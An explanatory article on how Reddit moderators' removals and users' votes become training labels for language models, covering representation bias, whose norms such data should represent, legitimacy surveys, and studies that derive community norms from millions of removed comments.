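# Whose norms online moderation data encodes, and how to detect and correct the bias

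## How removals and votes become training data

In community moderation, the members of an online forum govern it themselves. Volunteer moderators remove posts and comments that break the forum's rules, and ordinary users vote contributions up or down. Weld (2025), in *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale*, traces the moderator's role to USENET, a discussion network dating from 1980, where moderators had to approve a message before it appeared.

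Each removal or vote records whether somebody found a post acceptable. Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, use these records because they are abundant and cost far less than paying people for their opinions. A model trained on them can pick up norms, which are shared expectations about how people should behave in a given setting. These norms come from a forum's moderators and voters, who are mostly self-selected, but the model may serve people who have never visited the forum.

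### How a Reddit community works

Much of the research concerns Reddit, a discussion site that had 130.3 million daily visitors in the June quarter of 2026 (AdNews, *Reddit’s advertising revenue bolts with ‘real human perspective’*, 2026). Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that each have their own topic, rules and moderators, though one account works in all of them. Reddit says it has more than 100,000 active subreddits. They range from a group that shares photographs of failed sourdough loaves to r/science, which had almost 35 million members when Weld wrote.

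Anyone can create a subreddit, and its creator becomes the first moderator. Founders and senior moderators then recruit the others, typically without formal criteria. Some communities hold elections, but the results are seldom binding. Moderators are unpaid, and Reddit's code of conduct forbids them to accept compensation. They must uphold the site-wide rules but otherwise have wide leeway in what they prohibit and how strictly they enforce it.

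Weld compares two subreddits on the same hobby to show how far this leeway goes. r/cycling and r/bicycling both opened in May 2008 and have 1.4 and 1.2 million members. r/cycling had a single moderator, in place since 2013, while r/bicycling had thirteen. r/cycling's rules are all prohibitions, including bans on surveys and on pictures without a discussion topic. r/bicycling has neither ban. Its rules are mostly about how members should behave, and they cover antiracism, which r/cycling's rules do not mention. The same survey would therefore break a rule in r/cycling but not in r/bicycling, even though cyclists run both.

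Software makes some of the removals. Reddit's Automod tool looks for words, phrases or patterns that moderators have listed, and Android Authority (2026) notes that whoever wrote the list may have left the subreddit years ago. A newer tool, the Rules Hub, uses a large language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a rule, and moderators choose whether it flags or removes suspected violations. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later in the year. Removals made with the Rules Hub partly record its model's interpretation of a rule, so training on them passes that interpretation to another model.

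On Reddit, a logged-in user can give each post or comment one upvote or one downvote, and the score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which make a score of 8. It describes an upvote as a sign that the user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it, which are two different things. Some subreddits switch downvotes off. Reddit also keeps a running karma total for each user, but according to Android Authority's guide to karma, this total only approximates the votes a user has received. Below, "score" means the score of a single post or comment.

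Reddit orders posts by score and age, so early upvotes bring a post more readers and more chances of further votes. Pew Research Center notes that comments with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings. The resulting scores are very uneven. In *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, Vargo, Hopp and Masullo (2024) sampled 1.09 million posts from 100 of the most active subreddits in 2021 and 2022. The average score was 294, with a standard deviation about ten times as large and a maximum of 265,929. A post's score cannot fall below zero, so the scores of the least popular posts don't show whether readers mildly disliked them or were outraged.

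Similar-looking records from other sites mean different things. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also has upvotes and downvotes, but they are meant to measure usefulness. Under the guidance for Stack Internal, a version for private teams, users should upvote material that is useful and clear and shows research effort. The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted. Wikipedia editors revert changes they object to instead of voting on them. Reverting restores the earlier version of the page, and the page's public history normally keeps the rejected text and the account that rejected it. The objection may have been to vandalism, a missing source or the opinion expressed.

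Weld considers Facebook Groups the most similar to Reddit, since they also have formal membership and volunteer moderators who set rules. Instagram and TikTok are less similar because people there follow other users more than communities and each person gets an individual feed, whereas everyone who opens a subreddit's front page sees the same content. An auditor can apply the description of how Reddit works to Facebook Groups with modest changes, but would have to rewrite it for a platform where an algorithm picks a separate audience for each post.

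### One comment, from posting to label

Suppose someone in a subreddit for household questions asks whether guests should take off their shoes at the door, and another user replies, "Asking guests to take off their shoes is rude. Buy a doormat." The example and its numbers are invented, but people do disagree about this, partly by country.

The subreddit has 200,000 members. Automod finds no forbidden word and lets the comment through. About 3,000 people open the discussion, 1,200 scroll far enough to read the comment, and 60 vote on it, 41 up and 19 down, for a score of 22. One reader reports it as uncivil. The only one of the subreddit's five moderators who is online reads the report and decides whether "rude" insults the person who asked. If it does, the moderator removes the comment despite its 41 upvotes.

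Months later, a developer collects the discussion. Weld found that outsiders could still download Reddit's posts and comments in bulk, though the company has been restricting access. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Reddit changed its instructions to web crawlers in July 2024, which effectively left Google with exclusive automated search access. In June 2025, the publication reports, Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic for allegedly scraping its content to train a chatbot.

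The developer gets a table row with the comment's text, subreddit, time and score. Outsiders can't readily get individual votes or detailed moderation logs. From a score of 22 alone, the developer can't tell whether the comment received 41 upvotes and 19 downvotes or 22 upvotes and no downvotes, or who voted. If the moderator removed the comment, its text may also be missing. Researchers can sometimes recover it, though Weld warns that this raises ethical concerns.

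Missing text holds a further trap, because authors delete their own contributions as well. In the sample that Vargo and colleagues drew, moderators had removed 23.4% of the posts and authors had deleted 23.8%. Another 5.3% had met some other action, such as a spam filter or a copyright takedown. The researchers could separate these cases through the metadata attached to each post. A developer who simply treated every vanished post as a removal would be wrong about 45% of them, and would be teaching a model that the community had condemned what a writer had merely thought better of. (These are posts in large subreddits; the proportions for comments may differ.)

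Developers can then label the same comment, with the same sixty voters, in different ways. One who labels every comment with a score above 10 "good" will label the shoe comment "good". Another pairs it with a reply that scored 35 and marks that reply "preferred", which makes the shoe comment an example of the worse answer. If the moderator had removed the comment, a third developer might have labeled it "bad" or "offensive".

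Only a small share of the public has any say in this data. Most of the people a model might serve, however that public is defined, do not use Reddit on a given day. Many of those who do cannot vote, because voting requires a login, and Reddit counted only 50.7 million of its 121.4 million daily visitors in late 2025 as logged in. That ratio may change, since Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that by August 2026 the site was restricting access for people who do not log in. Only some users join any given subreddit, and only some members post or comment there. Voters are a different subset, which includes some members who only read and excludes some who write. The smallest group is the moderators, a handful of people who can cancel everyone else's votes.

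If people dropped out at random with respect to their views on shoes, the sixty voters would be a smaller, noisier sample, but still a fair one. The votes become biased when the people who remain hold different views from those who left. In late 2025, 43% of Reddit's daily visitors were in the United States, which could skew the votes on a question about household manners.

### Where the labels go

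Removals and votes can enter a language model's training at three stages. The earliest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word in a vast body of text from the words before it. Developers choose this text with a quality filter, a rule or program that selects which web pages to include, and the filter can be based on votes. For example, a developer might keep a web page only if a Reddit post linking to it reached a certain score. Reddit's voters would then have helped choose what the model learns from, including pages that have nothing to do with Reddit.

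A filter may also be a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. Trained on many comments that moderators removed and many that they left alone, it finds the features that best separate the two groups, then estimates the probability that a new comment belongs with the removed ones. Because it learns from the moderators' decisions and doesn't need to be given the rules, it also picks up any of their habits that show in the text, including those they wouldn't defend.

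After pretraining, developers often adjust a model using a reward model, which scores responses by the approval it predicts for them. Developers train the reward model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. The shoe discussion provides such a pair, with the question as the prompt and the two replies as the responses. The trained reward model can rank another model's draft answers or guide further training to make high-scoring answers more likely. The choices of sixty people in a household forum can therefore affect answers to questions they never saw.

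Developers also use community decisions more directly, as moral verdicts or labels of offence. In some subreddits, members describe a quarrel and others vote on who behaved badly. A developer can store the winning verdict as the correct answer. Removed comments can also be used as examples of offensive language. Developers use these labels to test models as well as to train them. If the test answers come from the same community as the training data, a model that has learned the community's peculiarities will score well, and the developer will not notice the problem.

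### Representation bias and two other kinds of error

Representation bias is a systematic difference between the norms in a dataset and those of its reference population, the people whose norms the dataset is supposed to represent. A difference is systematic if it goes in the same direction across many comments of the same kind. For example, if a subreddit's moderators consistently judge swearing more harshly than the reference population does, their removals have representation bias.

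A moderator who taps the wrong button makes a random error, and over thousands of decisions such errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A different kind of error occurs when a moderator removes a comment for being off-topic and a developer stores it as "offensive". That label would measure the wrong thing even if the moderators were perfectly representative of humanity.

The shoe comment allows the three to be put in numbers. Let *p* be the share of the reference population who agree that asking guests to take off their shoes is rude, and *q* the share who agree among the kind of people who vote in this subreddit. Let *m* be the share of those people who would upvote the comment for any reason at all, such as finding the doormat line funny. Finally, let *u* be the share of upvotes among the votes actually cast. The total error then splits into three parts:

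*u* − *p* = (*q* − *p*) + (*m* − *q*) + (*u* − *m*)

The first bracket is the gap in representation, the second is the error from measuring the wrong thing, and the third is chance. If *p* is 0.35, *q* is 0.55, *m* is 0.65 and 41 of 60 votes are upvotes, then *u* is about 0.68 and the data overstate agreement by about 33 percentage points. Of these, 20 come from who votes, 10 from why they vote and about 3 from chance.

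More votes shrink the chance term. If people vote independently, its typical size is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of votes, which is about 6 points for 60 votes and 0.6 points for 6,000. Voters who can see the current score may not vote independently, so the real improvement could be smaller. The other 30 points remain at any sample size, and a very large dataset can make a developer more confident in a wrong figure.

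The two lasting errors can also have opposite signs. Voters who agree with a comment more than the public does may still downvote it for its tone, so the score might match public opinion by accident. That match would not hold for politer comments. A developer with only Reddit's scores cannot detect this, because the scores contain neither *p* nor *q*. Estimating them requires asking both the voters and the reference population what they think about shoes.

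## Deciding whose norms the data should represent

In the shoe example, *p* was the share of the reference population who agreed with the comment. An auditor who picks a different reference population gets a different *p*, and so a different bias, from the same votes. The gap in representation is zero if the data only have to represent the kind of people who vote in the household subreddit, but it could be 20 points if the data have to represent everyone who might ask a chatbot about visiting friends. Auditors therefore have to choose the population before they measure anything.

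Anyone who asks for "representative" data still has to choose whose norms it should represent. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) finds that the word has no single precise meaning. It can mean that a sample is typical, that its proportions match a population's, or that it includes everyone who matters. These meanings can conflict. If a group makes up 1% of a country's population, a panel of 1,000 people that matches the population will include about ten of its members, which is proportionate but too few to show what the group thinks.

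A voting rule can't settle whose norms to use either. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that it seems unable to settle who has standing, how to measure their views and how to add them up. Someone has to decide who the voters are before counting votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), for instance, assumes in its model that the voters are an AI system's stakeholders and that the company controlling the system is not one of them. That assumption may well be sensible, but the model's results don't establish it.

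### One joke, five reference populations

r/AskHistorians is a subreddit where people ask questions about history and expect answers of academic quality. Its rules forbid jokes, anecdotes and digressions, and its moderators enforce them strictly. Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, studied it through interviews, observation and the complete log of one discussion, including the comments that moderators had removed. In that discussion, from April 2017, a user had asked about thirteen photographs of women performing a sex show for men in uniform. The question received 15,023 upvotes and 723 comments, of which 39 stayed up. One of the removed comments was a joke, at the women's expense, that likened the scene to a New England clambake.

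The first candidate for the reference population is the subreddit itself. In a 2016 census of its subscribers, 91.6% of respondents thought the moderators' efforts were about right. If a developer is building a tool to help these moderators, the subscribers' norms are the ones that matter, and the removal probably represents them well. But the census asked about moderation in general, not this joke, and its 3,893 responses came from a subreddit of about 500,000 subscribers. The respondents were 81% male and had an average age of 27.

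It is also hard to say who belongs to the community. When a question reaches Reddit's front page, it draws people who have never seen the rules. At one point a moderator counted 594 comments in the discussion, of which 534 were questions or complaints about the removed comments. One visitor would have preferred speculation and anecdotes to a page of deletions. If the reference population is everyone who uses Reddit, only a minority may support the ban on jokes, and the removals may be biased. The complaints don't establish this, though, because visitors who were content with the deletions had little reason to comment.

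A third option is to represent the norms of the people who will use the model. They have a strong claim because they receive its answers, but many have never visited Reddit. The same person might also want a sober account of a war in the morning and a comic sketch about it in the evening, so users' norms can only be measured for a stated situation.

Choosing a country's public includes people who never use the model but are affected by it, which would suit a government service. It also excludes everyone outside the country. The moderator who answered the question guessed that the photographs showed American soldiers in Korea. If so, a survey of Americans about the clambake joke would include the soldiers' compatriots but not the women's. Using all of humanity as the reference population would include both, but it is very expensive to sample, and most people have no view on how a history forum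 should treat jokes. People may also agree that humiliating someone is wrong but disagree about whether this joke does so.

How biased the data is depends on whose norms it should represent. Suppose that 90% of the subreddit's members want the clambake joke removed, compared with 70% of a chatbot's users and 50% of Reddit's users. Data that perfectly captured the members' view would be an unbiased record of the subreddit, but it would overstate support for removal by 20 percentage points among the chatbot's users and by 40 among Reddit's.

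The choice of whose norms to represent should depend on what the label means and whom the model's decisions will affect. "Breaks the rules of r/AskHistorians" concerns one subreddit, so its members are enough to check it. "Offensive", in a dataset for general-purpose chatbots, concerns a much larger group, so the auditor needs to ask the chatbots' users and probably the people the comments are about. Writing down the population, the situation and the exact question before looking at the data helps the auditor avoid picking whichever population makes the data look good.

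Gilbert chose r/AskHistorians because its rules are so unlike those of the rest of Reddit, so its strictness can't be generalized to other subreddits. But anyone building moderation data for any subreddit or other platform must still choose which population's norms the data should represent.

### From "the community approves" to "this is appropriate"

Anyone who uses removals or votes to teach a model how to behave is inferring that what a community approves of is appropriate, and therefore right. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) is an early and explicit defence of something close to this. It argues that machines can make ethical decisions without agreed ethical principles, by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas. Its wording is more careful than the inference, however. When a self-driving car has only grim options, the system picks the one that society, "as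 represented by the voters", considers least catastrophic. That describes what the voters think, and it shows what the car ought to do only if these were the right voters and they judged well. Critics made a similar objection to Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) explains how approval could make something appropriate. It uses "sanction" for anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, so an upvote and a removal would both count. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because others have done so before. In this theory, a behaviour is a norm when people, even strangers, conventionally sanction one another in ways that encourage it or discourage its opposite. If the moderators and members of r/AskHistorians consistently show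 disapproval of jokes, that alone makes jokes inappropriate there. The opposite norm might work just as well in a different community.

On this account, what a community approves of is appropriate almost by definition, but only for that community and in that context. Leibo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of context: the situation, the identities and roles of the people involved, and their culture. One reader told Gilbert that he didn't want to search through puns about Alexander the Great to find an answer, but the same puns would be welcome in a subreddit for jokes. A developer who deletes the column that names the subreddit but keeps the label "inappropriate" treats a local norm as universal.

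The theory also applies to chatbots. Leibo and colleagues argue that a chatbot has its own content moderation problem, since it must determine which of its possible answers are appropriate. Its task is harder than a human moderator's because it often lacks information about who is asking, why, and whether one person or many will see the answer. They think this is why so many chatbots sound like corporate customer service.

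They propose specialising models for different uses. In their example, two apps run on one language model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. A user who opens the comedy app accepts different norms, so a joke that would be out of place in the support app is fine there. On a larger scale, one company would provide a base model with basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers would adapt copies of it to their own norms. Each copy would keep learning from its own users, so the people giving feedback would remain similar to the people the model serves. The reference population for each copy would then be its users, and a developer would need a much wider population only for the base model's safeguards.

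Developers can also ask human raters to follow instructions regardless of their own opinions, as jurors are asked to apply the law. The ratings then mostly carry the norms of whoever wrote the instructions, so an auditor would need to study those writers' opinions rather than the raters'.

### From "this is appropriate" to "this is right"

Leibo and colleagues do not claim that whatever is appropriate is morally good. They point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms today can burden some people more than others. Women, for example, get more of the necessary but unrewarding tasks at work.

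Many of a forum's rules aren't about morality. r/AskHistorians bans jokes so that good answers don't get lost among them, and a moderator can remove a pun about Alexander the Great without thinking it immoral. The clambake joke breaks the same rule, but it also demeans real women who may have been performing under duress, as the moderator who answered pointed out. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a comment would still be wrong in a forum that allowed jokes. The pun would be fine there, but many people would say that the clambake joke would still be wrong. If a dataset records only that moderators removed both, a model could learn that puns are immoral or that demeaning someone is merely off-topic.

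Raters can help to draw the line between manners and morals. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) asked five people to rate which standards were involved in pairs of options, each written so that one option would be better than the other. The standards were moral, prudential, aesthetic, epistemic, and those of etiquette or social convention, and raters could give several of them high ratings at once. The study kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters chose the intended option and at least four saw the intended class of standard. An auditor could ask similar questions about a sample of removed comments. However, five people who are fluent in English are a small population, and others might draw the line elsewhere.

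A moral judgment may be mistaken even when a whole community shares it, so observed approval (what people did approve of) can differ from justified approval (what they have good reason to approve of). In Gilbert's discussion, some users doubted that the women's consent was an issue. The moderator gave them more historical background, and one conceded that it had changed their mind. A vote taken before that exchange would have recorded the view that this user later abandoned.

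A developer might use principles instead of people's votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that ethical principles could act as the "voters" that rank a model's outputs. The clambake joke would rank low under a principle against demeaning people, however many upvotes it had. But people have to choose the principles, perhaps by an earlier vote, and then the question of whose norms count applies to that vote instead. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) that standards of good reasoning are themselves norms that differ between communities. If so, people may not even agree on what would justify an approval. An auditor can at least check whether people still approve after learning the relevant facts.

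### When a community's settled norms are unjust

If a community's approval makes something appropriate, then a dataset can label cruelty as appropriate and still be accurate for a community with cruel norms. A forum for Holocaust deniers might remove historians' replies and upvote denials, and its data would have no representation bias relative to its own members. Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an extremist social network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say there is no single answer to whether the base model's provider should stop it, and they expect the question to occupy people for a long time.

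Their theory does offer a good reply to the worry that following a community's norms means freezing them. Norms often change because people inside a community say that it treats them inappropriately. Some members may dislike a norm but keep quiet because objecting is risky. Once they see that objecting has become less risky, they may abandon the norm quickly, and each person who does so makes it easier for the next. A model that follows the community will follow these changes too. An outsider who overrules the community can only apply another community's norms, which could also be unjust.

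This works better for an active community than for a dataset, which covers a fixed period and contains nothing from people who kept quiet. One African reader of r/AskHistorians wrote that they could probably answer some questions but chose not to because of how negatively people worded them. A woman who moderated the forum presented herself as a man to avoid gendered abuse. Neither objection would appear in a table of votes. Leibo and colleagues want models to keep learning after release, but this would help only if the people who object are willing to speak.

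The reply also explains how norms change but not why a change would be an improvement. Leibo and colleagues allow that some norms, such as those that minimise harm, may be universal, but they take no position on whether any are. Anyone who wants to call the abolition of slavery progress, and not just a change of convention, needs a moral argument from elsewhere. A developer needs one too to call a label "right" and not merely "accepted here".

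### Experts and the people a norm protects

If popular approval can be wrong, it might be better to ask people who know more, even if they don't resemble the public. On questions of fact, matching the public's views would mean copying its mistakes. r/AskHistorians already relies on more knowledgeable people for facts, and its moderators distrust votes partly because most voters can't judge a historical answer. One of the forum's recognised experts described finding mediocre answers that already had 30 or 40 upvotes by the time he arrived, while only 8 or 10 people saw his own.

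A similar argument supports asking the people whom a norm protects, who are likely to know more than others about what an insult does to them. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people judge the toxicity of a post more accurately when they share a social identity with its author. They also cite a study of drag queens, whose posts often receive high toxicity scores because of words that their community understands as playful. A proportionate sample of the public would include too few people with either kind of knowledge for their judgments to have much influence.

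But knowing history doesn't qualify someone to judge questions of dignity. The moderators of r/AskHistorians debated whether to remove the question about the photographs. They let it stand, and one of them later told Gilbert that it had become a platform for humiliating the women again. Members of protected groups also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed slurs, which their targets have adopted for their own use, vary within and between communities in ways that automated moderation misses. If a developer appoints a few members to speak for such a group, the choice of members may decide the answer. Choosing judges because the developer expects to like their verdicts would defeat the purpose of consulting them.

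Different groups can also share the decision. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies a procedure in which society excludes the options it finds indefensible but doesn't choose the final outcome. In content moderation, a broad public could rule out the worst material, and experts or the people most affected could decide the remaining cases within the limits the public sets. Jury learning, a technique for choosing whose judgments a model follows, is one way to put this into practice.

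### Whom Americans accept as moderators

Two American surveys asked who should make such decisions. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users nine real posts that people disagreed about, on subjects such as vaccination and race, with invented decisions to remove them or leave them up. Each of the 93 participants whose answers passed the checks saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. They rated each process on trust, fairness and related questions, for a total score between 5 and 25.

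Expert panels scored 1.68 points above juries, which the researchers had expected to do best, and 1.81 points above algorithms. No other difference between processes was statistically clear. Agreement with the decision mattered more than the process, with each additional point of agreement raising the rating by 1.87 points.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, dealt with this by telling people to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. They asked 3,000 Americans, sampled to match the national population, who should decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading". Each person rated 20 hypothetical bodies on a seven-point scale. Panels of three subject experts who did not confer averaged 4.17. The table gives the gap between that score and the scores of the other bodies in their basic form. For ordinary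 people, the basic form was a jury of three with no knowledge test and no discussion.

| Who decides | Points below subject experts |
|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 0.04 |
| Journalists | 0.45 |
| Politically balanced jury | 0.56 |
| Nationally representative jury | 0.73 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 1.02 |
| Computer algorithm | 1.20 |
| Head of the company | 1.39 |
| Coin flip | 1.39 |

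Juries of the platform's own users, the type most like Reddit's voters, were rated the least legitimate of the juries. Juries gained legitimacy when they grew from 3 to 30 members, when members had to pass a test of news knowledge, and when members could talk to one another. Growing to 3,000 members brought no further gain. A nationally representative jury with all three improvements averaged 4.21, about the same as the experts. Republicans rated the best juries above the best expert panels, Democrats did the reverse, and independents rated them about equally.

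Neither survey asked about volunteer moderators. Pan and colleagues left out community moderation because it depends on each community's norms and rarely separates writing rules from enforcing them. Martel and colleagues surveyed only Americans, asked only about misleading content, and showed them no actual decisions. The results may not hold for a moderator who removes a joke, or for a label such as "offensive".

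Both surveys measured perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept a body's authority. This is useful because people are more likely to live with a decision they dislike if they accept whoever made it, but it doesn't make the decision right. Thirty well-informed Americans could discuss the clambake joke and vote to keep it, and the panel's high legitimacy rating would not affect whether the joke wronged the women in the photographs. The ratings also depend on who is asked, as the split between Republicans and Democrats shows, so anyone using them to choose the judges first has to decide whose ratings to count.

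## What moderators' removals record

After choosing a reference population, an auditor's next step is to find out what the labels mean. A removed comment enters the data only if a moderator or a program detects it and identifies a reason to remove it, and a researcher then recovers its text. Each step affects which comments end up in the data, so the removals reflect more than whether comments broke a community's norms.

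Much of the later work builds on *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018). It looked for norms shared across 100 large subreddits by studying 2.8 million comments that their moderators had removed.

### Deriving macro, meso and micro norms

From May 2016 to March 2017, researchers recorded Reddit comments as users posted them, then looked up each one 24 hours later. Leaving out comments that users had deleted themselves, they found 4.6 million removals and recovered the text from their recordings. They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often take down a whole branch of a discussion along with the comment that started it. They also dropped subreddits with fewer than 5,000 removals and 18 where most comments weren't in English.

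Each of the remaining 100 subreddits had its own classifier, trained on that subreddit's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The classifiers' average F1 score was 71.4%, which made them useful but often wrong. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the classifier caught.

Next they ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments. Each classifier predicted whether its subreddit's moderators would have removed the comment if someone had posted it there. This produced a table with a row for each subreddit, a column for each comment and a yes or no in each cell. Each comment was posted in only one of the 100 subreddits, so most of the table consists of predictions.

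The researchers drew the macro norms, which most communities share, from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. To find narrower norms, they grouped subreddits with similar rows using a clustering algorithm. It worked best with ten clusters, of which six had 3 to 43 subreddits and four had only one. For each cluster, they selected comments that its own classifiers would remove but the rest mostly would not. The larger clusters gave meso norms, which some groups of communities share, and the single subreddits gave micro norms.

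Software sorted each cluster's comments into ten topics. In the last step, three human annotators read ten comments from each topic and wrote down which norm the comments seemed to break. They couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

| Type | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | 8 | Personal attacks; racist or homophobic hate speech; pornographic links; criticism of moderators |
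| Meso | 21 | Jokes and sarcasm (a cluster of 22 that includes r/science); links to illegal live streams (six mostly gaming subreddits); mockery of religion or nationality (r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool) |
| Micro | 15 | High-school science theories (r/askscience); film and TV references (r/AskReddit); arguing with the person who posted (r/creepyPMs) |

The types overlap more than the table suggests. Comments that only say thanks break a meso norm in two clusters but are also listed among the micro norms for r/AskReddit and r/askscience. Four of the 15 micro norms repeat meso norms in this way. A different number of clusters would probably have given different counts.

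Most of Reddit may also reject some comments that violate no macro norm. A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appears only at the meso level, in three subreddits, but the example given is an oblique remark about a country importing "rubbish". Racist slurs violate a macro norm, so the difference may lie in how openly a comment expresses hostility. A classifier also can't learn a norm that nobody in its subreddit has broken.

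Under one macro norm, moderators almost everywhere removed opposing views about Donald Trump, but which views counted as opposing depended on the subreddit. The sample included both r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, and r/hillaryclinton, and the algorithm put them in the same cluster.

### What a model learns from pooled removals

*Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) reports that r/askdocs allows medical advice and r/bodyweightfitness prohibits it. If a developer ignores this difference and labels every removed comment "inappropriate", medical advice removed from r/bodyweightfitness will get that label even though r/askdocs allows it.

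A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 comments like "Rest the knee for two weeks and take ibuprofen." 900 are from r/bodyweightfitness, where moderators removed 80%, and 100 are from r/askdocs, where they removed 5%. In total, 725 comments are labeled "inappropriate". A classifier trained on this data without knowing the subreddit will predict about a 73% chance of removal in both, which is close to the actual rate in r/bodyweightfitness but far above the rate in r/askdocs. If 900 of the comments had come from r/askdocs and 100 from r/bodyweightfitness, the prediction would be 12.5%, and the classifier would treat the same advice as acceptable in both.

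The result therefore depends on how much data each community supplies, and communities with the most removals supply the most examples of bad behaviour. In the 2018 data, r/The_Donald contributed 184,168 removals, about one in fifteen of the total and 33 times as many as r/jailbreak.

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used the same removals to compare classifiers trained on a single subreddit with one trained on pooled comments without subreddit names. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random removed comment above a random one that stayed up, where 0.5 is guessing. The single-subreddit classifiers averaged 0.90, and the pooled classifier scored 0.80. The gap may overstate the harm from pooling, because the pooled classifier was trained on 60 subreddits but tested on 97.

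They also trained an interpretable model for each subreddit to estimate how strongly particular words and phrases predicted removal. "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1 in r/politics, where users accused one another of being Russian spies, but averaged only 0.56 across subreddits. "Asian man" scored 0.96 in r/Games and 0.49 in r/politics. Presumably no moderator objects to the phrase itself, but a model trained on these removals could still treat it as a reason to flag a comment.

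The macro norm against criticising moderators is especially suspect because moderators produce the labels and benefit from the norm. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that contained the word "mod" but criticised nobody. Of 60 subreddit classifiers, 16 flagged all 50. The real data showed a similar pattern. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments that mentioned "mod", compared with half of all comments in the dataset. A chatbot trained on such labels could learn that discussing the people in charge is wrong, which many of its users would dispute.

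### Comments that no moderator judged

Developers usually treat comments that stayed up as acceptable. That assumes a moderator looked at them, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues warn that moderators don't see everything. If a share *v* of comments break the rules and moderators review a random share *r*, removing every violation they see, then the share of violations among the comments left up is

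*v*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *vr*)

If 10% of comments break the rules and moderators review 60%, about 4% of the comments left up are violations. Many classifiers could tolerate that much noise if review were random. But moderators often look at what members report, and members may rarely report insults aimed at outsiders. Those insults would then stay up, and a model trained on these decisions would learn that they are acceptable.

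In a sample of 2,000 comments, half of them removed, Ye and colleagues found that about 2% had stayed up although one classifier labeled them offensive and another predicted their removal. Most of these were highly offensive. Ye and colleagues suspect the moderators of bias, but the moderators may not have read some of the comments.

Software makes the opposite mistake and removes comments that moderators would have kept. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. Bots took 44% of these actions. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it blocked "tren" to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Another treated "europoor" as racism, although the user had applied the word to themselves in a joke about body fat.

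Moderators disagreed with one another, or with a bot, in about one case in seven. Where a bot acted first in a disputed case and a human last, the human had restored a comment that the bot removed 93% of the time. A researcher who checks once, 24 hours after posting, will miss any later reversal and record the bot's mistake as the community's norm. (The 24 subreddits are mostly political or controversial, so these rates may not hold for the rest of Reddit.)

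Moderators also act on whole discussions. Almost 40% of the comments in these logs were included because someone had put the entire thread under review, which is weak evidence about any one comment. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with an interpretable reason for the decision.

### Written rules and enforced rules

An auditor often can't fill in the missing reasons from a subreddit's written rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that about half of all subreddits have none, and many of the norms they found had no written counterpart. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for instance, removed historical references and Wikipedia links that no rule prohibited. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, also found that moderators didn't enforce most written rules. Many of those rules were about format and content,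 but the violations that moderators cited were more often about incivility and harassment.

Written rules can be hard to classify. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023, sorted them into 12 categories. The rules range from "Do not post users' personal information" to "don't be a dick". Agreement among three human coders was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best language model tested matched the coders' majority choice 67% of the time.

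Rules also change. Ye and colleagues found that moderators edited fewer than 1% of rules in a typical week, often only to fix punctuation, but small changes add up over years. *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (Stanley, 2025) describes a collection of rules from more than 300,000 communities, some of which were changing their policies to deal with a surge of AI-generated content. Data on removals from 2016 can't show how those communities view such content.

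### Linking each removal to a rule

Park and colleagues took the reasons for removals from moderators' own explanations. Their dataset, NormVio, starts from replies in which a moderator cited a rule by number or quoted its text, such as "this comment violates Rule 2". They recovered the text of about 20,000 removed comments, added 32,000 that had stayed up in the same discussions, and grouped the rules into nine types. The archive lacked the text of another 21,000 removed comments, just over half of the total removed. These missing comments are probably not a random sample, because an archive that copies comments some time after posting will miss those that a bot removed at once.

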